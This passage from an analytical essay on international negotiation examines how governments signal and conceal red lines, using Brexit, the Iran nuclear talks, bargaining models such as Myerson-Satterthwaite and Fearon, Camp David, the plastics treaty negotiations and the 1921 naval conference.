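Norway's arrangement gives it most of the single market, but it has to apply the market's rules, admit EU workers and pay. Switzerland has its own set of agreements with the EU, but it also accepts free movement and makes payments. Ukraine's agreement does not include free movement, but it ties Ukraine to EU regulations and gives the EU court a role in interpreting them. Turkey's customs union involves neither migration nor large payments, but Turkey must apply the EU's external tariffs to the goods it covers, so it cannot set those tariffs in its own trade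 deals. Only a free trade agreement like South Korea's or Canada's was compatible with everything the British government had said, and the step below that was no deal. According to Stone's *EU says final Brexit trade deal will be 'along same lines'*, Barnier soon drew this conclusion in public, saying that the eventual agreement would resemble those with South Korea, Japan and Canada.

The argument also depends on the premise that the EU would offer the United Kingdom only the kinds of relationship it already had with others. The British cabinet rejected this and said it wanted a "bespoke" deal, and a government source dismissed the slide to HuffPost as "an opening gambit, no more". The European Commission (2017) had itself attached a note saying that the slide was for information and did not prejudge later talks. The slide therefore combined declared British limits with an undeclared European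 one that was just as open to doubt.

The British lines were also less absolute than they sounded. The government had red lines against the EU court and against substantial payments, but it accepted eight years of the court protecting EU citizens in the United Kingdom and a final instalment of perhaps £40 billion. The government source offered the same terms as proof that the EU gives way, since Brussels had wanted the court's protection to last indefinitely and the exit bill had come down from £60 billion.

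The staircase did not account for another British promise, to avoid a hard border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, which was staying in the EU. Within hours of the slide's publication, a blogger quoted by HuffPost pointed out that this promise ruled out a Canada-style deal too, because a free trade agreement still requires border checks. No agreement could keep all of Britain's promises, though each was possible separately. The House of Commons rejected May's withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019, largely over this problem. Her successor, Boris Johnson, then agreed that Northern Ireland would keep following EU rules on goods, which moved the checks to goods arriving from Great Britain.

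On 24 December 2020 the two sides concluded a free trade agreement, the step Barnier had pointed to on his slide three years earlier. For Great Britain, the UK's main red lines had held through a change of prime minister, even though keeping them meant losing considerable access to the European market. That is better evidence of firmness than any speech. The EU had also held its line. But May's public promise that the whole country, including Northern Ireland, would leave the single market and customs union did not hold.

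### Iran and zero enrichment

Negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme are a harder test, because both sides have described their positions as red lines for more than twenty years. The dispute is about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Iran claims a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. American and European governments have at times demanded that it not enrich at all ("zero enrichment").

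Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, describes how Iran suspended enrichment under agreements with Britain, France and Germany in 2003 and 2004. In the second agreement, Iran promised to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans understood this to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently. Iran did not understand it that way, and the agreement collapsed within a year.

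In 2013 the United States and five other powers shifted their position and signed an interim accord with Iran in Geneva. The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) foresaw a final deal with "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". The wording let each side keep its principle, since Iran would have an enrichment programme but the text mentioned a right to nuclear energy, not to enrichment. The final agreement of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped enrichment at 3.67% for fifteen years and spelled out limits and inspections in 159 pages. Trump withdrew from it in 2018, three months after his director of national intelligence publicly judged that Iran was complying.

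When the two governments began talking again in April 2025, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, first spoke of limiting Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67%, and a day later said Iran must eliminate enrichment. The talks broke off in June, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, reports that Trump called Iran "stupid" in July for insisting on enrichment. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, notes that new talks were under way when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended* (2026) reports that the day before, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, told American media that Iran had offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium.

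During the war the American line began to shift. In April the White House still called its opposition to Iranian enrichment a "red line" for the president. In May Trump was reportedly willing to accept a 20-year suspension instead of a permanent ban. By 14 June the figure was 15 years, according to an interview described in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). Iran was open to a suspension but wanted a shorter one, so the two sides were now arguing, at least in public, about how long it should last.

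In the memorandum that Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June, the two governments agreed only "to discuss the issue of enrichment" and to seek a final deal within 60 days (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Full MOU Text Revealed, Trump Justifies Ending War* reported one foreign policy analyst's view that Trump appeared to have returned to accepting some enrichment. Acton saw the same kind of vagueness that had caused the 2004 agreement to fail. The accompanying ceasefire broke down after two weeks.

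The signals since then have been contradictory. In October Vice President JD Vance called for "meaningful" Iranian cuts. It was unclear whether he was retreating from the demand for zero enrichment in a final deal or describing preliminary steps that Iran would have to take to end the war, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). On 9 November Weiss relayed a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington had accepted enrichment at 3.67% under a Pakistani-Qatari proposal. Three days later Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry then denied having discussed any nuclear details, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).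 On 4 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure that both were giving Tehran the same account of the American position, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026). If even the go-betweens needed help to describe that position consistently, outside observers can hardly be confident of where the American red line is.

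Iran's refusal to give up enrichment permanently looks like a real limit. Its governments have kept to it since 2005 through heavy sanctions, two bombing campaigns and the killing of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But the limit is narrower than the right Iran claims, since Iran has accepted suspensions, caps and inspections.

A second Iranian red line is harder to judge. The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reports that on 20 November Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said that enriched uranium must not leave the country, but that "a fair solution" was possible. Yet Iran shipped almost all its enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, as part of the deal that lifted sanctions. After two attacks, Iran may value the stockpile more as insurance, or it may want more in return for giving it up. Enikos' *Ιράν* (2026) reports that Araghchi also insisted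 that the nuclear question could not be separated from Iran's other demands, which sounds more like a minimum for the whole package than a limit on one issue.

The American line has moved much more. The United States dropped its demand for zero enrichment in 2013, revived it under Trump, and by mid-2026 was discussing how long a suspension should last. The demand may have been a bargaining position throughout, or Trump may have meant it in April and found by June that the war had made going without a deal too damaging. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and Vance later blamed the war for the Republican losses in the midterm elections. The outcome is still open, because Trump has signed nothing that permits enrichment.

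Iran has a Level II too, although its voters have little say in it. *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026) reports that hardliners chanted death threats against the negotiators after the memorandum, and that parts of the Revolutionary Guards thought its nuclear terms unacceptable. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, permitted the signing but made it known that he had a "different view". The Supreme National Security Council must approve any further deal. An American negotiator cannot easily tell how much these opponents restrict Araghchi and how much he finds them convenient.

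### Telling a limit from a bargaining position

A government may call a term a red line because it would rather have no deal than give way on it, or as a bargaining position that it would give up if that were the only way to save the deal. The difference is what the government would do if it had to choose between its position and the deal, which may never happen.

Negotiators can get some evidence of how firm a red line is beforehand by asking who could block the deal at home, whether they have the votes or the weapons to do it, and what they would lose if there were no deal. A government's past behaviour is more informative than its statements, especially if it held to its position despite serious consequences. Iran's refusal to end enrichment permanently is therefore more credible than its refusal to export uranium, because it has exported uranium before. Another useful sign is whether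 the government has turned down generous compensation. A refusal suggests that the limit holds regardless of the rest of the package, since a government that was only holding out for better terms should have accepted.

These clues can still mislead, because governments misrepresent their positions to each other. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output after publicly resisting it to the end. Putnam found that Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and used the foreign pressure to overcome opponents at home. Only his closest advisers suspected this, and most American officials at the summit did not understand what he was doing. In a study of international crises that Putnam cites, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found that governments only occasionally tried to assess each other's internal politics,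 and did it badly.

Even in hindsight, an outsider cannot always tell whether a red line was real. When a government crosses its own red line, as happened with Australian beef and American policy on enrichment, it may have been bluffing, or having no deal may have become worse. Sometimes the government itself did not know its limit until the other side accepted its offer.

Putnam mentions the tactic of submitting a trial agreement for ratification and letting it fail. The House of Commons' three votes against May's deal in 2019 had the same effect, whatever she intended. EU negotiators learned that her deal could not pass, but not which deal would, and each defeat used up time before the deadline for leaving.

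## Why parties hide their limits, and what that costs

A government that reveals the least it would accept will probably get little more than that, as the exporter in the beef talks would if it admitted that 30,000 tonnes was enough. Each side therefore wants the other to disclose first, and each has a reason to overstate what it needs. A government that really is at its limit gains little by saying so, because one that could concede much more would make the same claim.

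Governments can also mislead each other about how much a deal would hurt them. A far-reaching trade agreement may close whole industries in one country. If its partner later threatens to leave unless the terms are improved, that country cannot easily go back, so it can reasonably ask for compensation in advance. But, as Urpelainen (2012) argues in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, a country that would cope easily has a reason to claim that it is vulnerable too. The claim may earn it compensation from a secure partner or save it from having to compensate a vulnerable one. In Urpelainen's model, a secure state and a vulnerable one fail to reach a deep agreement even when they have a forum in which to describe their situations and the joint gains would easily cover the compensation.

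### Worthwhile deals that fail

When both sides exaggerate, they can miss a deal that both would have accepted. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a simple sale no bargaining procedure can fully prevent this. Under their assumptions, no procedure makes a buyer and a seller trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and only then. The assumptions are:

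- One seller has one indivisible item, which one buyer can buy for money, and neither is averse to risk.
- Each knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only how likely the various possible values are for the other. The two values are independent.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, and any value within them may occur, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worth making.
- Either can refuse to take part, so the procedure cannot leave anyone expecting a loss.
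- No outsider adds money.

Suppose government A wants government B to open a market. Opening it is worth between 0 and 1 to A and costs B between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A can pay B to do it. The deal is worthwhile whenever A's benefit exceeds B's cost, which happens half the time.

Suppose government A writes down an offer at the same moment as government B writes down a demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle halfway between the two. Suppose also that A's benefit is 0.6 and B always demands its true cost. A gains 0.09 on average if it honestly offers 0.6, but 0.12 if it offers 0.4. With the lower offer, A loses the deals in which B's cost is between 0.4 and 0.6, but pays less in the deals it still gets. B has the same incentive to inflate its demand.

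The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out what each side proposes when both make their best reply to the other. A offers two thirds of its benefit plus 1/12, and B demands two thirds of its cost plus 1/4. With a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, A offers 0.48 and B demands 0.52. Because the offer is below the demand, they miss a deal that would have been worth 0.2 to them jointly.

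With these strategies, the two governments reach a deal only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces a larger total gain, however many rounds or mediators it has. Any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides report their true values to a go-between, who then bluffs for them, so they only had to find the best procedure of that kind.

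Half of all possible deals would be worthwhile, but the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 1/4 in only (3/4)²/2, or 9/32, of them. So seven out of every sixteen worthwhile deals fail. The proportion of value lost is smaller, because the deals that fail have the least to gain. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gain would be 1/6. The best procedure yields 9/64, about 84% of that. An outsider could close the gap with a subsidy, but it would have to be at least 1/6, which is the entire average gain from dealing.

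These fractions apply only when all values are equally likely. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) covers a wider range of cases, showing that private information destroys at most half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A fixed price is a crude procedure, but it gives the two sides no reason to lie about their values, because what they say cannot change the price. In the example above, a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5 would still deliver three quarters of the possible gain.

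The theorem also applies only when the governments can't be sure that a deal acceptable to both exists. If everyone knew that A's benefit was at least 0.6 and B's cost at most 0.4, the governments could agree to settle at 0.5 every time. They might still haggle and fail, but agreeing to that rule would avoid it. Hidden limits are therefore most dangerous when governments do not know whether a zone of possible agreement exists.

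### Holding out for the better deal

Governments that fail to agree today can try again next year, so hiding limits does much of its harm by delaying agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that both want an agreement but prefer different versions of it. Each holds out until one accepts the other's version. Both then have to carry out the agreement, and either can cheat until the other notices.

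In the model, an agreement produces a benefit of 1 in each period, which the two states share. State 1 receives x under its preferred deal and y under the other, where x is larger than y, and state 2 receives the rest. Until they agree, having no agreement costs them c1 and c2 per period. The discount rate, r, measures how much less they value a benefit for each period they must wait for it, so patient states have a low r. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is:

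(x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

Suppose x = 0.6, y = 0.4, c1 = c2 = 0.2 and r = 0.1. Winning the better deal then gives a state an extra 0.2 in every future period, which is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2 today. By waiting one more period, the state loses 0.6, which is the 0.4 it could have had from the worse deal plus the 0.2 it loses by having no agreement. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other state gives in at a rate of at least 0.3 per period, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If both states give in at that rate, the first does so after about 1.7 periods on average.

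If r falls to 0.05, the better deal is worth 4, so each state is willing to wait for half the chance of winning it, and the expected delay doubles to 3.3 periods. This waiting is wasteful because each state is indifferent at every moment between giving in and continuing, so on average it does no better by holding out than by giving in at the start.

Fearon's first version assumes that the states know each other's costs. In a second version, each state knows only its own cost of having no agreement, which lies between 1 and 2, and the winner takes the whole benefit. At r = 0.1, a state with a cost of 1.5 gives in after about 4 periods, and one with a cost of 1.2 after about 11. The state with the lower cost is in the stronger position, but it can prove this only by waiting longer than a weaker state would. Halving r doubles the waiting times.

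The Kennedy Round of trade talks looked much like this. The main concessions came in May 1967, when the American president's negotiating authority from Congress was about to run out. John W. Evans, whose account Fearon quotes, explained that the Americans put off a final compromise until they were sure they could get nothing more. The other parties waited too, because they thought the United States could not risk letting the round fail.

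The same reasoning suggests that states will argue longer over agreements they expect to last. If central banks plan to support a currency for a few months, a year spent arguing over how to share the work would use up the whole benefit. A border treaty may hold for generations, so even a small advantage is worth a long wait. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this on a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements and those with an end date. This supports Fearon, although permanent agreements may also be slower because they tend to cover harder subjects.

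Patient states can still settle without a long delay. In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 per period without an agreement, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Even with the whole benefit at stake, the states settle within a year about 63% of the time.

### Why states do not bargain hard over terms they cannot enforce

A state has no reason to hold out for a better deal if the other side will break it. In Fearon's model, once a state notices cheating, both stop cooperating for good. A state with a share z therefore keeps the agreement only if r multiplied by the time it takes to detect cheating is no more than ln[(a + c)/(a − z)], where a is what a cheat gains per period before the other side notices and c is what the state loses by having no agreement. The table shows how patience affects both stages when a is 1.5 and the other numbers are as before.

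| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of winning the better deal | 2 | 4 |
| Expected delay, if the states do not settle at once | 1.7 periods | 3.3 periods |
| Longest detection time at which both deals hold | 4.4 periods | 8.7 periods |

Patient states can enforce an agreement more easily, because a state that cheats loses future cooperation that it values more, but they also argue longer over the terms. Unequal deals are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share loses little when cooperation ends. At r = 0.1, a 90–10 split would hold only if the states could detect cheating within about 1.9 periods.

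If states would detect cheating too slowly for any deal to hold, Fearon expects them to talk about how to improve monitoring, sign something vague or not bargain at all. His example is arms control in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it feared that inspectors would spy. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, used the talks mainly to win over public opinion. A ban on all nuclear tests stalled over inspections, but in 1963 the two countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Once satellites could count missile sites, the two countries bargained seriously over missile numbers in the SALT I talks.

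The early Cold War also fits the other half of the model. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting much in return. He was willing to bear the cost of an arms race because he expected the Soviets to give in first. Fearon thinks this willingness to hold out mattered more than the difficulty of monitoring, but the two are hard to separate, since an official who prefers to wait can always cite the lack of inspections as the reason.

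If states seldom bargain seriously over terms they cannot enforce, the record of serious talks will contain many disputes over terms and few failures over enforcement. The scarcity of those failures does not show that enforcement is easy. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about finished treaties in 1996, arguing that governments make commitments only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce.

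### Where treaties differ from the models

Fearon's model allows only two possible deals. He considers this probably his most restrictive assumption, since governments can usually propose something in between. If governments can offer any split and know how much delay hurts each other, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know how much delay hurts the other side, the theory makes no single prediction. Long standoffs remain possible, because a government may refuse a fair compromise to show that it can hold out.

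In many models of crisis bargaining, one state makes an offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, a later and more optimistic paper, objects that real governments often exchange several offers and then settle, and that it is unclear why they would stop negotiating to fight a destructive war. Its model allows counter-offers, and peaceful agreement is then possible as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. Patience keeps the parties talking in this model and lengthens the standoff in Fearon's, but the two results are compatible because slow talks may still end in a deal.

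Treaties also cover many issues, which can reduce the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two parties bargaining over two assets. If each party owns one and the assets are worth more together, a procedure that captures every worthwhile trade can exist, because each party has so much to gain from completing the pair. If one party owns both, no such procedure exists. For assets that partly replace each other, the results reverse. Adding an issue to a treaty may therefore help or make no difference, depending on how it fits with the others.

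Negotiating many unrelated issues together should help more reliably. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many independent decisions can bring the loss close to zero. Their procedure limits how often each party can claim to care strongly, so a delegation cannot call every article vital.

Governments usually exchange concessions rather than money, and this too may weaken the theorem. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that each party values money separately from the item, and found that fully efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. It is hard to know whether governments' preferences meet this condition, because that information is private.

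The effect of having many parties depends on whether one can replace another. In large markets the loss almost disappears, as a later version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* notes, because a buyer who meets a stubborn seller can go to the next one. A government that needs Russia's signature on an arms treaty cannot use Brazil's instead. But a state that holds out risks exclusion if the others can go ahead without it. In Fearon's model, this risk works like a higher discount rate and shortens the delay. During the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled.

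Uncertainty about the other parties can even make governments more generous. Before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each government proposed only its own contribution. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2018) analyses a version of this process in which a single rejection delays the whole agreement. If everyone knew how much delay the others would tolerate, each government would pledge only what suited itself, because its partners would accept a slightly smaller pledge rather than wait. When nobody can predict this, a small pledge risks rejection, so governments offer more, though still less than would be best for the group. The uncertainty in this model comes from future events that affect each government's patience, not from governments hiding what they know.

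The possibility of renegotiation can also help negotiators, because governments have less reason to fight over the first version of a treaty if they can revise or leave it. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, describes limited duration as a form of insurance against unforeseeable events. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2003), by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, concludes that agreements are easier to reach when they include escape clauses, which let a country suspend an obligation if it accepts an agreed penalty.

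But a government may also refuse a good deal because it fears what its partner will demand later. Urpelainen gives the example of a joint European fighter aircraft, which France and West Germany discussed from 1983 to 1985. West Germany wanted an equal partnership. France would not agree without a large side payment, partly because it feared that West German firms would take the technology and compete with France in export markets. The two governments could not agree on how to divide the work and the gains.

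Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a related problem by having people repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. The more likely they were to meet again, the less efficient the results were, because nobody could commit to being fair once they became stronger. Elections add to the uncertainty, since a new government may reopen what the old one agreed. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2016) models talks during which one government may lose office, and finds that this threat can either help the talks or make them fail.

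## How successive rounds bring limits into the open

Governments that hide their limits still learn about each other during talks, because every proposal draws some response. Jonsson (1983), in *A Cognitive Approach to International Negotiation*, describes this as testing expectations. Each government starts with a belief about how the other will react, makes a move, and keeps or revises the belief based on the reply. This learning is unreliable because a government that thinks its adversary is hostile may see a concession as a trap.

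### One round, from instructions to report home

A round begins with instructions from the capital. Spain and the United States opened talks in Madrid in November 1974 about four military bases on Spanish soil. The American delegation came to extend the existing agreement and adjust the payments for inflation, but Spain wanted a new relationship, through either NATO membership or an American security guarantee. Druckman, who worked from the records of the sessions, notes that the Americans expected to finish quickly. The talks took ten rounds over fourteen months. Each round lasted about four days, and the rounds were usually a month apart.

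Delegations present their positions, question each other's and look for signs of flexibility. Some have more freedom to do this than others. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet style of negotiation*, American veterans of the arms talks observed that both superpowers' delegations had to follow instructions, but that the Americans had more room to explore. A delegation that may only read out its brief reveals little about what its government would accept.

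After each round, the delegation reports home. Meerts (2014), in *Diplomatic negotiation*, cites Machiavelli's advice to envoys to work especially hard at gathering information and sending it home. Officials compare the report with what they expected and decide whether to change the delegation's instructions. In the bases talks, the American side set up internal committees between rounds to prepare for the next one.

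A refusal at the table can mislead the people who read these reports. In the ninth round, the Americans offered a concrete proposal and the Spanish delegation rejected every point. Druckman attributes this to Madrid's lack of a consistent policy and to quarrels between the delegation's diplomats and officers. In the tenth round, the delegation would not even acknowledge a framework that its own foreign minister had drafted with Henry Kissinger. Spain returned to the talks after the dictator Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and signed in January on terms that favoured the United States. Druckman thinks Spain might have done better earlier, when the Americans were still willing to make concessions they no longer needed to make by the end.

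### Questions, hints and conditional offers

Delegations have several ways to look for a limit without asking about it directly. The mildest is to ask a technical question. In the hypothetical beef talks described earlier, the exporter might ask how the importer's customs service would divide a quota of 35,000 tonnes among companies. The exporter concedes nothing by asking, but it is probably at least considering a quota of that size. The importer can ask in return how many tonnes the exporter's approved slaughterhouses could supply, and the answer may show that a demand for 50,000 tonnes exceeds what the exporter could ship.

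A delegation can go further with a "non-paper", an unsigned document without official status that it can disown if the other side reacts badly. *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations*, which examines the test-ban and SALT I talks, concludes that direct official communication impedes concessions because it draws attention to status and bargaining reputation. But an unofficial hint is easy to misunderstand, as Moscow and Washington found in the test-ban talks after private conversations about the number of inspections.

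Conditional offers usually reveal more. When one side says "if you accept A, we could consider B", the reply shows which of the two matters more. In the version of the beef talks that included wine, the importer might ask which comes closer to what the exporter needs: 45,000 tonnes of beef with no change on wine, or 38,000 tonnes with the cut in the wine tariff. The exporter values the wine concession as much as 12,000 tonnes of beef, so it prefers the second package. The importer learns that the concession is worth more than 7,000 tonnes to the exporter, but not that the second package is exactly the least the exporter would accept.

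The exporter has some reason to answer honestly, because if it pretends to care more about beef, it may end up with the package it likes less. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) argues that talks covering several issues show each side what the other would fight for and what it considers less important. Trager thinks this experience shapes later relations between states much more than the documents they sign. Talks about a single number reveal less, since one side wants it higher and the other wants it lower.

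### One draft at Camp David

A government can also tell a mediator in confidence what it would accept. In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days at his Camp David retreat with President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel. Sadat opened with a harsh official paper, but he privately gave Carter a list of concessions that Egypt could make later, so Carter knew from the start that the paper did not describe Egypt's limits.

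Sadat and Begin argued so bitterly in their first meetings that Carter kept them apart for most of the remaining time. The American team wrote a draft, took it to each delegation in turn, asked what was wrong with it, revised it and went back for more criticism. By the end they had produced about 23 versions. Wagner credits this single-text method to Louis Sohn, an international lawyer.

The method works partly because criticising a draft is easier than making a concession. Neither Egypt nor Israel had proposed the American text, so neither lost face when it changed. The mediators could also compare objections from one version to the next and see which were only about wording, because rewording ended them. An objection that survived every rewording probably marked a limit, or at least something the government would give up only for a large concession in return. Each leader had to accept or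 refuse the whole text only once, at the end.

One remaining objection concerned the Israeli settlements in Sinai, the territory Israel was to return. Sadat would not let them stay, and Begin had sworn never to dismantle them. Near the end of the talks, Begin agreed to let the Israeli parliament decide, after Ariel Sharon, the minister most closely associated with the settlements, told him by telephone that he would not oppose their removal. Parliament approved the agreement later that month by 84 votes to 19. Removing the settlements was therefore within Israel's win-set, even though Begin could not order it himself.

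Governments also have reason to exaggerate to a mediator. Sadat was unusually open, perhaps because he wanted a closer relationship with the United States as much as a treaty with Israel. Mediators may also misunderstand what they hear. Carter left Camp David believing Begin had promised to stop building settlements in the West Bank throughout the coming talks on Palestinian self-government, but Begin insisted he had agreed to stop for only three months.

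### Brackets and chair's texts in the plastics talks

More than 170 countries take part in the UN talks on a treaty against plastic pollution, too many for one person to take a draft to each in turn. They work on a common text instead, in which any delegation can bracket wording it doesn't accept or add an alternative. The brackets show where delegations disagree but not how strongly. Because brackets are easy to add, and a delegation may later remove them in exchange for a concession, a draft usually has many more brackets than red lines.

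The plastics treaty talks began with an agreement in principle. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a binding treaty on the full life cycle of plastic, including its production, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. The timetable was two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Delegations received a first full draft of about 30 pages before their third session, in Nairobi in November 2023, and their additions more than doubled its length. After the fourth session, in Ottawa in April 2024, the draft had over 3,000 brackets.

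The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, then replaced this draft with a much shorter one. The version from the Busan session in December 2024 had 22 pages and about 370 brackets. When the talks resumed in Geneva in August 2025, delegations raised the number of brackets to almost 1,500 within days.

A chair's text can break this pattern, because governments have to judge a complete package instead of defending their preferred wording. On the next-to-last scheduled day in Geneva, Vayas Valdivieso presented one that contained no article on plastic production. Both camps rejected it at once. Countries that wanted strong measures said it lacked binding commitments and would reduce the treaty to a weak plan for managing waste, while oil-producing states said it crossed their red lines and failed to narrow the treaty's scope, according to TRT World's *Plastic pollution treaty talks in turmoil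 as nations reject draft*. His next text, presented during the final night, called current production levels unsustainable in its preamble but still set no limit on them. It also failed, and the session ended without a treaty.

The oil producers refused a text without any cap on production, so their concern must have gone beyond a cap in the treaty itself. They apparently also wanted wording that would stop the treaty's members from adding one later. The other camp's rejection is harder to interpret, because a government that rejects a draft while there is still time to improve it may still prefer that draft to no treaty.

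Vayas Valdivieso resigned that autumn, and in February 2026 governments elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, to replace him, according to Chemical Processing's *Countries Elect New Chair for Global Plastics Treaty Talks* (2026). Cordano has worked mainly through informal meetings with the heads of delegations and a document he calls an "aid to negotiations". The August version put the sentence about unsustainable production in brackets. According to Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*, Amy Youngman, a lawyer at the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, takes this as a sign that the sentence will be removed. She also objects that closed meetings make it hard for outsiders to know whether the published text reflects all the options. Delegations may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders then have only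 the chair's drafts to show them what was said. Cordano responds in Packaging Insights' *UN Global Plastics Treaty* that decisions on production are up to the member states, not him.

After a meeting in Bangkok in late September, Cordano issued a revised version with a new article on the treaty's scope, which would exclude "[levels of] production of [monomers and] plastic polymers in primary forms", as quoted in Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*. If governments keep "levels of", the treaty could not limit how much plastic companies make, but it might still regulate how they make it. If they delete those words, the treaty could not regulate the production of raw plastic at all. They could also delete the whole exclusion, and production limits would remain possible. Most of the dispute can therefore be about a few words, so the total number of brackets is a poor measure of how far apart governments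 are.

The talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production, and the EU has said it cannot accept one that deals only with waste. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Taken literally, these positions leave room for a treaty that goes beyond waste by phasing out harmful products and chemicals but does not limit production. However, the plastics industry opposes rules on chemicals, and many of the 100 countries may find such a treaty too weak. Cordano considers the differences solvable. After four years, governments know what divides them, but they still cannot tell whether a zone of possible agreement exists.

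### Reading the other side's telegrams

Governments sometimes learn each other's limits through espionage. The Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921 with an American proposal to scrap dozens of large warships and fix the size of the main fleets. Japan could have 6 tons of battleships and battlecruisers for every 10 tons that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan asked for 7, which its naval planners considered the minimum needed to defend their home waters.

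An American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November Tokyo told its negotiators to try for 10:6.5 if they could not get 10:7. If that failed, they could accept 10:6, provided that the powers agreed not to strengthen their fortifications in the Pacific. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, held to 10:6. Japan accepted that ratio in December, along with a freeze on fortifications across much of the western Pacific, and was allowed to keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*.

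The telegrams revealed Japan's limit on the ratio and showed that it depended on what Japan got on fortifications, so 10:6 alone might have been unacceptable. They also made it safer for Hughes to hold out, since he now had good evidence that Japan would give in.

Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Hughes had proposed 10:6 before anyone decoded the list. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, already thought his country could not afford an arms race with the United States. The best-known account comes from Yardley's own 1931 book, and he had good reason to make his office look important.

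Jonsson explains that intercepted messages are so valuable because governments discount what an opponent tells them, which the opponent can manipulate, and look for signs that it did not mean them to see. Such a source lasts only while the other side is unaware of it. When the Japanese public learned from Yardley's book that the Americans had read their government's instructions, there was an outcry, and Tokyo tightened the security of its codes.

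### Inspections that Washington could not accept itself

Druckman observes that governments think seriously about what they would accept only once talks are under way. The United States did so with two demands for inspections at almost any time and place, one for a ban on chemical weapons and the other for the INF treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to a common account, it made the demands expecting the Soviet Union to refuse, and retreated when the Soviets accepted in 1987. Documents from the time support much of this account, but the two retreats came four years apart.

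| Date | Intermediate-range missiles | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | | The United States proposes inspections of government sites at 24 hours' notice, without a right of refusal |
| March 1987 | The United States proposes sweeping inspections, including of suspected sites | |
| April 1987 | The Soviet Union presents its own draft treaty | |
| July 1987 | Mikhail Gorbachev agrees to eliminate the missiles worldwide | |
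| August 1987 | The United States cuts back its inspection plan | The Soviet Union accepts inspections without a right of refusal |
| September 1987 | The United States presents a new draft and an inspection protocol | |
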